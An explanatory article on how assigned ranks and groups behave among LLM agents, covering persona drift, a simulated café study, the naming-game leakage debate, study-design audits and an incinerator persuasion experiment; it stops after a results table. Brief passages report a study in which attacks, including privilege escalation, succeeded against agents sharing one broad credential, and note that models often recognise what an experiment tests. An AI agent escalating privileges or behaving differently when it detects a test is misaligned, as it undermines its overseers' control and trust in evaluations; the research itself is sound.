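# Social dynamics among LLM agents: how assigned hierarchies break down, and how new ranks and groups form

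## What rank and group membership mean for language-model agents

An LLM agent is a large language model that runs in a loop with instructions, a memory and actions it can take, such as sending a message or using a software tool. Developers now run many agents together. Some teams divide a programming or research job, while others simulate people so that a researcher can watch an opinion or a rumour spread. *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (2025) describes a well-known early case, the Generative Agents town of 2023, whose 25 agents settled into daily schedules and gossiped.

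Agents in such a community may adopt one member's proposals and ignore another's, or treat certain peers better than the rest. Researchers describe these patterns with sociological terms such as status, hierarchy, group and identity. "Hierarchy" can refer to a ranking stated in a prompt, a restriction enforced by the software, or a pattern researchers find afterwards by counting what the agents did, and a finding about one of these often does not apply to the others.

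### One turn of an agent

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as an LLM plus a harness. The harness is ordinary code that assembles the prompt, calls the model, reads the answer and carries out the action named in it. The model keeps nothing between calls. The textbook writes it as a function f(p) → a, from a prompt p to an answer a, and running it does not change its parameters. If an agent acts as though it remembers yesterday's quarrel, or its own rank, the harness has put that information back into the prompt.

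Suppose a company uses five agents to develop a piece of software: a manager, three programmers and a tester. When the tester's turn comes, the harness starts the prompt with general instructions, which list the available actions and the answer format. It then adds the preset identity, which is the role, opinions and relationships that the designer wrote before the interaction started. In this case, the agent tests code and reports to the manager. The harness then adds memories selected from a stored record and the messages that have arrived since the last turn. In one message, the second programmer proposes dropping a feature. The model produces a reply, perhaps a message to the first programmer supporting the idea. The harness delivers it and logs the sender, addressee and text. The message is part of the first programmer's prompt on the next step, and it may return as a memory ten steps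 later.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a simulated café on this cycle of identity, observations, memories and action in *Beyond Preset Identities*. The record is much terser in the point-sharing games of *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026). There, an agent's history consists of lines such as "A7 (Blue team) gave you (Gold team) 4 of 10", and it holds about thirty logged events after ten rounds.

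In symbols, the message of agent i at step t is

mᵢ(t) = f(Iᵢ, Hᵢ(t), Oᵢ(t)),

where Iᵢ stands for the instructions and preset identity, Hᵢ(t) for the retrieved history and Oᵢ(t) for the newly arrived messages. Whatever i sends to j turns up in Oⱼ(t + 1), and later perhaps in Hⱼ. Only the first of the three inputs stays fixed.

This is why the past interaction competes with the original prompt. If a preset identity is 200 words long and each step adds five 60-word messages, the identity makes up 40% of the text after one step and about 3% after twenty, provided the harness keeps everything. The history is also more specific than the identity. One line ranks the manager first, while dozens of messages may show the team answering the second programmer and ignoring the manager. The pattern recorded in an agent's history is an observed norm, and a model that continues text in keeping with what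 came before is likely to follow it.

A smaller share of the text need not mean less influence, since a model could in principle give its opening instructions priority at any length. Attention, the step in which a model computes how much each earlier piece of text contributes to the next one, may explain why the instructions lose influence. *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024) measured the share of attention that falls on the system prompt, the opening block of instructions, and found that it declines over the turns of a conversation. The growing length of the text does not fully explain this decline. If attention were spread evenly over all earlier text, the share would fall as the text grew, even within a single turn, but there it levelled off. The paper shows that attention decay and instruction drift occur together, and hypothesizes that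 the decay helps cause the drift.

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) measured how far four recent models drifted from an assigned persona, a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day. Judge models that had not seen the persona rated each stretch of four turns for symptoms, on a scale from 0 to 54. Without reminders, the mean score fell from 27.5 to 7.6 over 28 turns. Re-sending the full persona slowed the later decline by 35–38%, and a two-sentence reminder slowed it by 22–27%, but neither stopped it. Repetition may help because recent text carries more weight, although the experiment did not test this. The experiment also excluded milder personas, which hardly drift, so a role closer to a model's ordinary manner, such as a polite manager, might last longer.

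The speed of drift also varies. *ContextEcho* (2026) placed 23 models in long coding sessions and measured departures from the default assistant character that their providers had trained into them. Some models departed almost at once, others after tens of steps, and one hardly at all. The models were reading sessions from elsewhere, so the result reflects the effect of a long history in the prompt, whoever produced it. *The Assistant Axis* (2026), which tracked models' internal activations, found only slight drift in coding and writing conversations and the most in therapy and philosophy conversations. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), which concerns agents that talk to one another, cites a 2024 experiment by Baltaji and colleagues in which instructions to debate unexpectedly made personas less stable. A designer who wants lasting roles therefore has to consider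 more than the choice of model. *LLM-enabled Social Agents* (2026) treats long-term social coherence as a property of the agent's whole architecture, including what the harness stores and when it returns that material to the prompt.

### Three things called hierarchy

The manager's prompt contains a line that puts it in charge, and the other four agents' prompts contain a matching line. This is an assigned hierarchy, an order of rank that the designer sets, usually only in the prompts. *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (Barkett, 2026) draws on research into human organisations, which separates formal hierarchy (job titles, reporting lines, organisational charts) from informal hierarchy, which grows out of interaction, often within minutes. A title in a prompt resembles formal hierarchy but is much weaker. In a firm, higher rank usually comes with control over resources, while the agent's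 title comes with nothing except the text. If the manager writes "do not release before Friday", the programmers receive this as one more message, which they may follow or ignore.

Suppose the company now changes the software so that the code repository accepts a release only with the manager's approval. The programmers can still ignore every instruction and agree among themselves that the second programmer is the real leader, but they need the manager's approval to release code. This is an enforced permission, a right or limit that the software around the agents imposes and that talk among them cannot change. *AgentCap* (2026) describes one way to build it. A gateway between agents and tools forwards a call only after checking a signed authorisation for that action and resource. An agent that delegates work to another cannot give it more authority than it has itself.

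Many systems lack such a lock. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) built a default runtime modelled on common agent frameworks: the main agent holds one broad credential and passes it unchanged to its sub-agents, and the agents decide by their own reasoning what is permissible. All four attacks it tested on this runtime succeeded, including a privilege escalation. Where locks exist, they tend to be coarser than the division of labour. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) points out that companies grant permissions by role and change them slowly, while assignments change by the hour, so an agent can usually access far more than its current work requires. If it is responsible for one folder and a colleague for the next, that division may exist only in written text, with no permissions to enforce it.

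The remaining sense is influence: how far other agents answer, repeat or adopt what an agent puts forward. Nobody writes it down in advance. A researcher has to measure it from behaviour, and each study does so in its own way. Zhang and colleagues count the messages an agent sends and receives and call the total conversational prominence. That is a measure of traffic, and an agent can attract a lot of traffic because everyone disagrees with it, which is why they also read the messages. Barkett measures deference, a change in one's own judgement towards that of another agent. Two models rate the same film review between 0 and 1, see each other's rating, and may revise. A model defers if it moves towards its partner by more than 0.01. Since two equals may also move towards each other, the sign of rank is the difference between them:

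asymmetry = P(junior defers) − P(senior defers).

The three orders can easily differ in the software team. The manager ranks first by title and is the only agent that can approve a release, while the second programmer has the most influence. When a study reports that an assigned hierarchy broke down, measured influence has usually stopped matching the titles. This doesn't change an enforced permission, but it may affect how the manager uses it, because the manager is also a language model and bases its decision to approve a release on a prompt full of the programmers' messages.

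### Labels, clusters and boundaries

"Group" also has several meanings. A group label is a word in the prompt, as when three agents are called "Blue" and two are called "Gold". A cluster is a set of agents that exchange more messages with each other than with the rest. An analyst finds it in the record, and the agents themselves may be unaware of it. For example, two programmer agents who work on the same file will form a cluster because the work requires them to exchange messages.

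A boundary exists when members treat insiders and outsiders differently in comparable situations, for instance when the first programmer approves code from Blue colleagues with little scrutiny but criticises the same code from Gold ones in detail. The agents that share a group with the one deciding are its in-group, and the others are its out-group. Chen measures the boundary by having an agent divide ten points among an in-group member, an out-group member and, in one version of the task, itself. In-group favouritism is the in-group member's points minus the out-group member's. If an agent gives them 5 and 2 points and keeps 3, its favouritism is 5 − 2 = 3. An even split gives 0, and the value is negative when the out-group member receives more.

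None of the three implies another. Agents can carry labels and still share evenly, or cluster around a task without favouring insiders. They can also favour individual peers they recognise by name, which looks like loyalty to a group. Chen distinguishes these cases by giving an agent the same choice with the label shown or hidden and the history included or withheld, then comparing versions that differ in only one respect.

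### The human theories behind the experiments

Much of this design comes from the minimal-group experiments that Henri Tajfel and colleagues began around 1970. They divided people into groups on a trivial basis, such as a preference for one painter over another, and asked them to distribute money or points among others identified only by code number and group. Participants did not allocate to themselves, had no history with the recipients and gained nothing from their group's total. They were fairly even-handed, but still gave more to their own group, and some accepted a smaller sum for it if that widened its lead over the other. Tajfel's explanation became social identity theory, which holds that people base part of their view of themselves on the groups they belong to, so they want their own group to compare well. Studies of agents have copied the design, including the condition that deciders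 give up nothing by being generous. Chen shows that this condition matters a great deal for language models.

Expectation states theory, developed by Joseph Berger and colleagues, is about rank within a group with a task to do. Members form expectations of each person's competence, using cues from outside the task, such as occupation or gender. Those expected to be more competent get more chances to speak and a more favorable response, so they gain influence, which appears to confirm the expectation. In Berger's 1972 experiment, as Barkett describes it, pairs of enlisted Air Force personnel judged whether rectangles contained more black or more white. Each believed that their partner held a different rank, although both had the same one. They chose an answer, saw their partner's choice, and chose again. The theory predicted that people who thought their partner outranked them would keep their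 first answer less often.

The human experiment is persuasive because military rank is irrelevant to judging the area of a rectangle. Barkett deliberately changed this by giving his agents status descriptions that concern expertise in the task they perform. A model that defers to a self-described expert on film reviews may therefore simply be using the best information it has. The same caution applies to borrowed theories generally. If agents produce the pattern that a theory predicts for people, they may do so for a different reason, such as continuing the kind of text in which juniors agree with seniors.

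### Homophily and null models

Homophily is the tendency of similar agents to be linked more often than chance would produce. Whether a group shows homophily therefore depends on how "chance" is defined. A null model makes that definition explicit by randomising the data to show what would appear without the social process in question.

Six agents, three Blue and three Gold, form 15 possible pairs, of which 6 have two members of the same colour. If every message went to a random pair, about 40% of messages would stay within a colour. If an analyst finds that six out of ten messages did, that is weak evidence that agents favour their own colour, because random pairing gives six or more about one time in six. Sixty out of a hundred would be much stronger evidence, because random pairing gives that many less than once in ten thousand tries.

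Even then the null model may be the wrong one. Suppose each Blue agent is four times as active as each Gold agent, and each message's sender is drawn in proportion to activity, then its recipient in the same way from the other five. Now 61% of messages stay within a colour, although no agent pays attention to colour. Blue agents meet each other often because they are busy, which is enough to account for the surplus. Network researchers therefore often shuffle the links while holding each member's number of links fixed. But if the Blue agents are busy because they seek each other out, this stricter test removes part of the effect that the analyst is looking for.

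Clusters should also be compared with an appropriate null model, because the usual algorithms search for the division with the densest links inside groups and will find one even in a random network. A surplus of links inside groups that remains after this comparison can still have several causes. The agents may prefer their own kind, or the designer may have given similar agents a shared task or room. In a mixed population, where agents run on different underlying models, agents on the same model may also meet more often because they take up the same topics.

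## An experiment in which an assigned hierarchy gave way

In the simulated café of Zhang and colleagues, the owner starts as the busiest agent, but 75 steps later most of the attention goes to one of her staff and a tourist. The message counts support a smaller claim than that the assigned hierarchy gave way, and features of the café could have produced the change without any contest over rank.

### The cast and its instructions

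All ten agents ran on GPT-4o. Eleanor Finch owns the café, Mason Liu and Jade Herrera are her staff, and Marisol Reyes cleans. The customers are two regulars (Caleb Morris and Nina Takahashi), two students (Ava Ramires and Leo Zhang) and two tourists (Emily Novak and Jonas Müller). Each agent's preset identity contains a role, goals, and descriptions and evaluations of certain other agents. These descriptions are not always mutual. Marisol's preset describes all nine others, while Jonas's describes only Ava and Leo. Mason and Jonas do not appear in each other's presets.

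The researcher joined the conversation as an eleventh participant, like the others. For the first 25 steps, a language model played the researcher and wrote short messages. During the next 25, a human took over at chosen moments and held longer conversations.

Job titles are the only source of rank in this design. Zhang and colleagues set no explicit order among the six roles and describe no enforced permission for the owner. Eleanor's seniority therefore comes only from what the word "owner" suggests to the model, and she had no power that the others could have taken from her.

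### What happened over 75 steps

At step 1 Leo asks Jonas, "Why does it feel like no one's saying what they really mean?" At step 12 he asks Ava whether her silence protects a truth or a wound. Two loose circles form. Leo, Ava and Jonas keep returning to such questions of authenticity, while Eleanor, Mason, Nina, Caleb and Marisol discuss strategy and how the café is run. Eleanor sends and receives the most messages, just ahead of Ava, and Leo comes third.

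In the second phase, steps 26 to 50, the researcher first asks Eleanor whether the café's sense of order comes from the language of certain people or the arrangement of the space. She answers that it comes from both, and two steps later she asks whether an observer reshapes the space more than the participants do. At step 37 the researcher asks Jonas how many selves people carry in the café, and whether any of them "deserve to lead our interactions". The agents take up these themes and discuss labels, contradiction and trust. Eleanor is still the busiest, and Leo drops to last place.

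Zhang and colleagues started the confrontation themselves at step 51, with a scripted event at the bar counter. In it, Leo complains loudly that he keeps hearing the same voices, and Caleb replies that structure holds them together. The event included instructions to observe, interpret, reposition or respond. A second batch at step 52 continued the quarrel and added instructions about de-escalation, alignment and reflection. A scene of tense silence followed at step 56. The agents wrote their own replies, though. Emily asks Leo about silencing voices, Ava asks him about his challenge to Caleb, and Leo asks Caleb about conflict and coexistence. Leo and Caleb together receive 15 of the 42 messages in steps 51–55, but only 8 of the 114 in steps 61–75.

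By then the conversation has moved to Mason and Jonas, who had exchanged no messages in the first 50 steps. At step 67 Mason suggests to Jonas "frameworks to align these values as a group". Two steps later he proposes structured collaboration, and at step 71 Jonas asks for actionable steps. At step 74, though, Jonas asks whether relying on structure could hinder more nuanced progress. In the last 15 steps the two send each other 24 messages and receive 38 more from seven other agents. Words such as "framework", "structured" and "collaboration" appear in one message of the first phase, two of the second and 37 of the third.

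One explanation is that agents respond to and amplify ideas they share, whatever the speaker's rank. Mason's proposal enters Jonas's prompt, Jonas's reply repeats part of it, other agents receive the repetition, and soon several agents' histories are full of frameworks. Zhang and colleagues give a related but more cautious account, "discursive stabilisation", in which a few expressions keep recurring and later replies centre on them, including replies that object. They interpret Mason and Jonas as sharing a problem more than a view. They also describe the outcome as a shift in how participation is distributed while the roles stay in place, which is well short of a hierarchy collapsing.

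### What the message counts show

The table gives Zhang and colleagues' counts of the messages each agent exchanged with the other nine in each phase. The last column is the difference between the counts with and without the researcher.

| Agent | Role | Steps 1–25 | Steps 26–50 | Steps 51–75 | With the researcher, by phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mason | staff | 42 | 50 | 69 | 8, 0, 11 |
| Jonas | tourist | 40 | 44 | 60 | 0, 7, 3 |
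| Caleb | regular | 30 | 47 | 43 | 7, 1, 2 |
| Eleanor | owner | 54 | 52 | 41 | 9, 10, 22 |
| Jade | staff | 39 | 41 | 35 | 0, 4, 1 |
| Emily | tourist | 30 | 49 | 32 | 0, 4, 5 |
| Marisol | cleaner | 47 | 45 | 30 | 7, 0, 9 |
| Ava | student | 53 | 50 | 28 | 0, 13, 0 |
| Leo | student | 48 | 32 | 28 | 0, 8, 9 |
| Nina | regular | 45 | 44 | 22 | 6, 0, 9 |

Eleanor's decline is slight. She took part in 25% of the agents' messages in the first phase and 21% in the last, when an average agent takes part in 20%. If the researcher's messages are included, her totals are steady at 63, 62 and 63. In the last phase, she talked more to the researcher and less to the other agents. She lost first place because Mason and Jonas became much more active.

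Mason and Jonas's rise depends heavily on the messages they sent each other. Without the 25 they exchanged in the last phase, Mason would have 44, barely ahead of Caleb's 43 and Eleanor's 41, and Jonas would tie with Jade at 35. Subtracting these messages may somewhat understate the pair's standing, since they might have written to other agents instead. The 38 messages from seven others also show that interest came from beyond the pair. Even so, a ranking by total messages cannot distinguish an agent the whole group follows from one that exchanges many messages with a single partner.

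Jonas did not really change sides either. He began among those discussing authenticity and ended up planning frameworks with the staff, but he kept talking to Ava, his earlier partner, and their exchanges grew from 9 to 12 to 17 messages.

### Measuring whether an order has broken down

Spearman's rank correlation is a common way to compare two orderings of the same items:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

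where n is the number of items and d is the difference between an item's two ranks. Identical orders give 1, reversed orders give −1, and unrelated orders give values scattered around 0.

In an invented café, the designer ranks six roles from highest to lowest: owner, staff, regular, student, tourist, cleaner. Early on, influence follows that order, except that staff are just ahead of the owner and students are just ahead of regulars. Four roles are one place out, so Σd² = 4 and Spearman's ρ = 1 − 24/210 = 0.89. Later, the owner and the tourist hold each other's assigned places, while the other four roles are in their own. Two roles are now four places out, so Σd² = 32 and ρ = 1 − 192/210 = 0.09.

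A single swap took the coefficient almost to zero, so a low ρ does not mean that the whole order has broken down. Chance is also a problem with only six roles, which have 720 possible orders. Only 12 match the designer's order at least as closely as the early pattern does, but nearly half match it at least as closely as the later one. One run with a ρ of 0.09 is therefore not enough to tell whether the hierarchy broke down or never had any effect.

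In the real café, Zhang and colleagues used ρ to compare the ten agents' traffic in the first phase with their traffic in later phases. The value was 0.245 for the second phase and −0.396 for the third. With ten agents, a coefficient has to exceed about 0.65 in size to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so the negative value is not good evidence of a reversal. The order had also loosened by the second phase, before any confrontation.

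Some of that shuffling is probably noise. If each of the 227 messages in the second phase had connected two agents picked at random, the totals would be at least as uneven as the real ones more than half the time, so the ranks in that phase mean little. But in the last phase, random pairing would practically never produce totals running from 22 to 69, so something other than chance must explain the concentration on Mason and Jonas.

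These coefficients don't measure how well traffic matched the assigned hierarchy, because they compare traffic with earlier traffic and not with job titles. A comparison with titles requires an assumed order. With the order taken from the invented café and traffic averaged within each role, ρ is 0.37 in the first phase and 0.43 in the last. By this rough measure, traffic matched the job titles slightly better at the end than at the beginning. The students and the cleaner were busier than the staff in the first phase, and Eleanor's first place was about the only part of the expected order that ever held. Ranking the customers differently would change the values of ρ, but the cleaner would still have started out busier than either member of staff.

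### Other causes within the café

The agents' preset instructions can explain much of the early circles without any social process. The ten sets of instructions contain 44 of the 90 possible descriptions of other agents, so agents who chose partners at random would send about 49% of their messages to agents described in their own instructions. In the first phase, 75% of messages went to such partners. Jonas's instructions describe only the two students he formed a circle with, and Mason's describe five agents, including every other member of his circle.

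That share fell to 56% in the last phase, so the presets did lose some influence. But most of the change again came from Mason and Jonas. Messages to partners not described in the sender's preset rose by 31 between the first phase and the last, and the pair accounted for 25 of the additional messages.

The researcher's influence is harder to rule out. In the first phase, the researcher persona exchanged messages with only five agents (Eleanor, Mason, Nina, Caleb and Marisol), and the same five made up the circle discussing how the café is run. The persona may have joined an existing circle or helped to create one, and we cannot tell which from a single run. Comparing the phases does not isolate the researcher's influence either. Zhang and colleagues call the second phase the period of extended researcher participation, but the researcher exchanged more messages in the third phase (71, compared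 with 47 in the second), when the scripted events also occurred. The researcher's questions were also about the subject of the study. Asking an owner to account for the order in her café, and a tourist about what deserves to lead, invites the agents to treat leadership as open to question.

The scripted events may also have supplied the vocabulary. In the step 51 scene Caleb defends structure, and the step 52 instructions mention alignment. Fifteen steps later Mason proposes frameworks to align the group's values, and then structured collaboration. The events could still have influenced him after that delay, since an old event can come back as a memory. Zhang and colleagues say they chose the coordination words after reading the finished record. That is reasonable for describing a conversation, but it makes the jump from 2 to 37 weak evidence for a general process.

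All of these difficulties would matter less if the café study had been run many times, but it was run once, with no comparison condition. Nobody knows how often Eleanor would keep her place, or whether Mason would rise again. The paper's other study, about a proposed waste incinerator, had ten runs of each condition.

The run shows only that, in at least one society of GPT-4o agents, two agents with no special rank and no earlier contact drew far more attention than expected by chance, and being the owner did not secure Eleanor the central position. This gives designers some reason to doubt that a job title will determine which agents get listened to. The run does not establish that rank was ever effective, that a challenge to it caused the change, or that the other agents followed Mason in any sense beyond writing to him.

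### Are the agents retelling what they have read?

Two wider objections apply to the café experiment and to most others like it. The first concerns training data. In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) raised it against an experiment with a naming game. In that game, the software pairs agents at random and each picks a word. If the words match, each agent gains 100 points; otherwise each loses 50. Each agent sees the history of its own rounds, and after enough rounds the whole population settles on one word. The experimenters had presented this as a convention that arises without central direction.

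Barrie and Törnberg replied that such games appear in the models' training data. They gave the rules to 14 models, ten times each, and asked what the set-up resembled, what the best move was after a match, and how the game would end. Most models identified a coordination game and answered that repeating a successful choice is best. Fewer, though still many, predicted that the whole group would converge. Agents would produce the same record whether they worked out a convention with their partners or reproduced a textbook result, so the record alone cannot establish which happened. Barrie and Törnberg also pointed out that the simulation code trims an agent's word list to the last matched word, which makes later matches on that word more likely whatever the model does.

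In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), who ran the experiment, defended the trimming rule as a standard part of the game. They also noted that agreement within a pair can work against agreement in the population. If one pair settles on F and another on J, and all four agents keep using the winning move they know from textbooks, the population stays divided. The experimenters also asked the models whether they were facing a single player or a whole population, and every answer was a single player. So the models seem to know a good move for two players, but that move alone does not lead a population to consensus.

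Their other evidence is behaviour that a memorised strategy would not produce. A small committed minority could overturn an established convention, although the standard advice is to keep to the winning word. Populations of one Llama model even abandoned a shared word with no minority pushing them. Populations also leaned towards particular words even though their agents had shown no preference when tested individually. An agent that sees only its own history, and believes it has one partner, has no way of knowing that a tipping point is due, even if the model has learned about such tipping points from the published literature.

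For this game, the reply is more convincing than the critique. Barrie and Törnberg show that the models could draw on their training data, but not that this explains the results. Their broader warning still holds, and Flint Ashery and colleagues accept part of it. They ran informal trials with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or refuses, and the answers of most models they questioned attributed their choices to the existing literature.

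The agents in the café have no textbook solution to recall, but they may be completing a familiar story. In fiction, a newcomer often challenges the regulars, someone defends order, and a sensible person steps in to help everybody work together. A model given the first half of that plot might well write the second. If so, talk of collaboration should follow almost any scripted quarrel, whoever is in the room. Changing the names in the scene, or replacing the quarrel with a dull event of the same length, would be an easy way to check this.

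How much this matters depends on what the experiment is for. A sociologist who wants to learn about people from simulated cafés has a serious problem if the agents are reciting. A company whose agents ignore their manager has the same problem whether or not the pattern came from novels. But if the behaviour appears only when a model recognises a familiar scene or an experiment, results from a simulated café may not apply to the company's software team.

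### Missing controls

The second objection is about study design. The largest study to raise it is *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), whose September 2026 revision checks 576 simulations from 350 papers against six requirements. Agents should differ from one another (profile), react to what other agents actually do (interaction) and keep an internal state that changes over time (memory). Prompts should not steer agents towards the result (minimal control), models should not be able to tell what the study is testing (unawareness), and claims about people should rest on data from people (realism). The revision found that 91.1% of the simulations failed at least one requirement and only 14 met all six.

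The audit tested unawareness by having six recent models identify each study's aim from its instructions alone. They were right 65.2% of the time, compared with 50.8% for older models in a pilot review of 39 papers, so the problem seems to grow as models improve. When the audit repeated five published experiments under stricter conditions, the reported effects often disappeared or reversed.

The figure of 91.1% is easy to overread, because a study can fail a requirement and still reach a true finding, and a study of agents for their own sake has little need of human data. The breakdown by type of study is more useful for judging the café. Among the open-ended agent societies that the audit could score, 87.5% passed on unawareness, the second-highest share of any type, because there is no famous experiment for the agents to recognise. Only 37.5% passed on minimal control. The café has the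 same weakness, since its prompts told agents how to attend to a quarrel and the analysis then examined where their attention went.

Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026) argue in *Behavior is Not Enough* that the same collective behaviour can have different causes, and that an experiment has to remove the possible causes one at a time. Their twelve agents played 20 rounds in groups of four. In each round an agent received 10 points and decided how many to put into a common pot, which the software multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally among the group. Each contributed point returns only 0.4 to the giver, so an agent gains most by keeping all its points, even though the group gains most when everyone contributes everything.

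The experiment varied three features. In some versions, each agent privately reported after every round what others typically contribute and what one ought to contribute. In some, the groups talked before contributing. In others, the agents rated one another, and the ratings influenced who played together next. Each version ran ten times on each of four small models.

The private questions were the only feature that raised contributions on all four models, by between 0.58 and 1.39 points. They were meant as a measurement, but the answers went back into the agents' later prompts, so Muralidharan and colleagues also treat them as an intervention. Discussion did not reliably raise contributions beyond the effect of the questions, but it brought agents' expectations of what others would give much closer together. By the last three rounds, the typical spread in these expectations was about 0.1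 points with discussion and 0.32 without it.

Both results matter for interpreting what happened in the café. If a private question about norms can change how agents behave, then a researcher can also change their behavior by asking the owner in conversation where order comes from. Discussion can also make agents agree without changing what they do, so a shared vocabulary of frameworks is weak evidence that anyone accepted Mason's lead.

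Some recent experiments meet these objections. Chen gave agents in a point-sharing game false histories in which each group had favoured the other. The agents then favoured the other group too, on all fifteen OpenAI models in the study. An agent repeating the psychology of group loyalty from its training data would have favoured its own group. This answers the training-data objection for one kind of behaviour, because the experimenter controlled the history and could reverse it. The café experiment did not control its history, which came from a single run.

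### A test that would settle it

The café experiment needs to be repeated with three features varied independently: the researcher, the scripted confrontation, and a divisive issue that the agents have to decide, such as whether to reserve the best tables for regulars. Each feature can be present or absent, which gives eight versions. Running each version twenty times makes 160 runs.

A run without the confrontation should receive a neutral event of equal length at the same steps, to keep the amount of new text the same. The researcher should ask the same questions at the same steps in every run. The goals and temperaments should rotate among the roles, so that the owner sometimes has Mason's personality, and the software should shuffle who has a description of whom. Otherwise the researcher would mistake an effect of character or acquaintance for an effect of rank.

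The experimenters would also have to state an explicit ranking of the six roles in the prompts and choose their measure of influence before the first run. Message totals are inadequate, and a better measure is how often other agents adopt an agent's proposals, as judged by readers who see the messages without names or roles. Each run then gives one correlation, ρ, between assigned rank and influence for its early steps and another for its late steps. The result of interest is how far ρ falls between them. If the early ρ is already near zero, the prompts never established a hierarchy that could break down.

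The experiment needs this many runs because ρ is noisy. For six roles in random order, its standard deviation is 1/√5, or about 0.45. Comparing the 80 runs that include the researcher with the 80 that do not gives a standard error of about 0.45 × √(2/80) = 0.07, which should usually be enough to detect a difference of 0.2 in the late ρ. Two single versions of 20 runs each would have to differ by about 0.4 for the difference to be detected as reliably. The whole experiment takes roughly 120,000 agent turns. Chen's study used 3.3 million model calls, so cost is not much of an obstacle.

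If ρ falls even in the runs with no researcher, no quarrel and nothing to decide, then accumulating conversation is enough to weaken an assigned hierarchy, and the café result reflects a general pattern. If ρ falls only after the scripted quarrel, the agents were responding to the script. If agents amplify views they share, whatever the speaker's rank, the hierarchy should weaken mainly when there is a divisive issue, and the agents who adopt a proposal should be those who had already taken that side. If agents on both sides rally to whoever first says "frameworks", they are responding to the wording rather than to a shared view.

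## How a model's leanings become a group position

Zhang and colleagues suggest that agents in the café with different assigned roles united around views they already shared. Those views may come from the model itself. A preset identity may make one agent an owner and another a tourist, but the same model writes both agents' messages, and training has given it leanings. A leaning that comes from training rather than the preset identity is called an endogenous stance. Agents that share one may agree even when their assigned roles differ.

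A leaning shared by every agent on a model can help explain which position wins, but not why one particular agent gains influence. If each agent, asked alone, picks the environmental side of a question 60% of the time, thirty agents who never talk to each other will still produce an environmental majority about 82% of the time, and three hundred will do so almost always. A group position can therefore arise without any social process. To show that interaction matters, researchers have to show that a group reached a position its members' separate answers would not have produced.

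### The incinerator dispute

Zhang and colleagues looked for endogenous stances in a simulated community of thirty GPT-4o agents, where the government plans to build a waste incinerator on a vacant plot. Ten environmental advocates oppose the plant, ten supporters of economic growth want the jobs, and ten residents are neutral. A human researcher joins as a new resident and argues for the environmental or the economic side, using either facts and reasoning or appeals to fear, empathy and values. After 21 steps, the agents give their final attitudes and rate their trust in the researcher from 1 to 10.

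Rational environmental arguments worked best. Nine of the ten neutral agents moved to the environmental side, and trust averaged 8.5 among the advocates, 7.8 among the neutral agents and 7.3 even among the economic supporters. Emotional appeals for the same cause had less effect. Rational economic arguments moved few agents, and the advocates' campaigning sometimes pushed opinion further towards the environmental side. Emotional economic appeals, which equated denying jobs with abandoning people, earned the least trust but changed more attitudes than the rational economic arguments did.

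Zhang and colleagues conclude that the agents share the outlook of a "liberal elite", educated and committed to the environment, which can override their preset identities. The 90% figure does not show this, because it concerns neutral agents, which have no preset stance to override. The claim has to be tested on the economic supporters, which do have one, but the paper is inconsistent about them. One passage says that rational environmental argument significantly shook their stance, while another says that it was ineffective against opposing views.

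The design also made advocates inclined to spread information rapidly and neutral residents more susceptible to their neighbours, but gave economic supporters no matching tendency. Neutral residents may have moved because advocates were more active and they themselves were easier to influence. Six of the ten neutral residents also had university degrees, compared with three economic supporters and two advocates, and a model may associate degrees with environmental views. Finally, the researcher took part in real time and expected arguments that matched the agents' leanings to work better, so the economic case may have been argued less well.

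The reported significance levels are not conclusive. The test on trust uses 120 ratings, ten for each combination of camp and strategy, and treats them as independent. They appear to be the ratings of individual agents in one simulation per strategy. For example, five 8s and five 9s would give exactly the advocates' mean of 8.5 and standard deviation of 0.53. Thirty agents who have spent 21 steps talking to each other about the same speaker provide much less evidence than thirty separate communities would. If the simulations were repeated, this test does not include the repeats. The test on emotions has a similar problem. Its 252 observations match 21 successive steps for each of the twelve combinations, and an agent's mood at one step probably carries over to the next.

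### Three measures, tested

Zhang and colleagues then repeated the experiment with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 8B. At step 21, each agent gave its stance from 1 (economic growth) to 7 (environmental protection) and its trust in the researcher, this time also from 1 to 7. Three measures summarise the answers. If agent i has preset stance sᵢ, final stance fᵢ and trust tᵢ, and there are N agents, then

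Innate Value Bias = mean of fᵢ − 4,

Persuasion Sensitivity = (1/N) Σ |fᵢ − sᵢ|,

Trust-Action Decoupling = the share of all N agents with |fᵢ − sᵢ| ≥ 1 and tᵢ ≤ 3.

The last of these is meant to capture agents that change their stance although they distrust the person persuading them.

In an invented example, four agents have preset stances of 4, 4, 1 and 7, final stances of 5, 6, 1 and 6, and trust ratings of 3, 6, 2 and 2. The final stances average 4.5, so the bias is 0.5. The agents moved by 1, 2, 0 and 1 points, so the sensitivity is 1.0. The first and last agents moved at least one point while rating trust at 3 or lower, so the decoupling rate is 50%.

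The table gives the results for the four models. Each cell lists the strategies in this order: economic emotional, economic rational, environmental emotional, environmental rational.

| Model | Innate Value Bias | Persuasion Sensitivity | Decoupling (%) | Mean trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.3, 0.2, 1.6, 1.5 | 1.1, 0.9, 1.3, 1.3 | 40.0, 0, 6.7, 0 | 3.8, 5.0, 4.7, 5.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 | 10.0, 3.3, 13.3, 10.0 | 3.7, 3.9, 3.7, 3.8 |
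| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.5, 1.4, 0.9, 1.3 | 2.0, 1.9, 2.1, 2.0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 6.9, 7.0, 6.8, 6.8 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.9, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 | 1.9, 1.3, 1.2, 1.5 | 6.7, 0, 0, 3.3 | 4.9, 5.2, 4.9, 4.9 |

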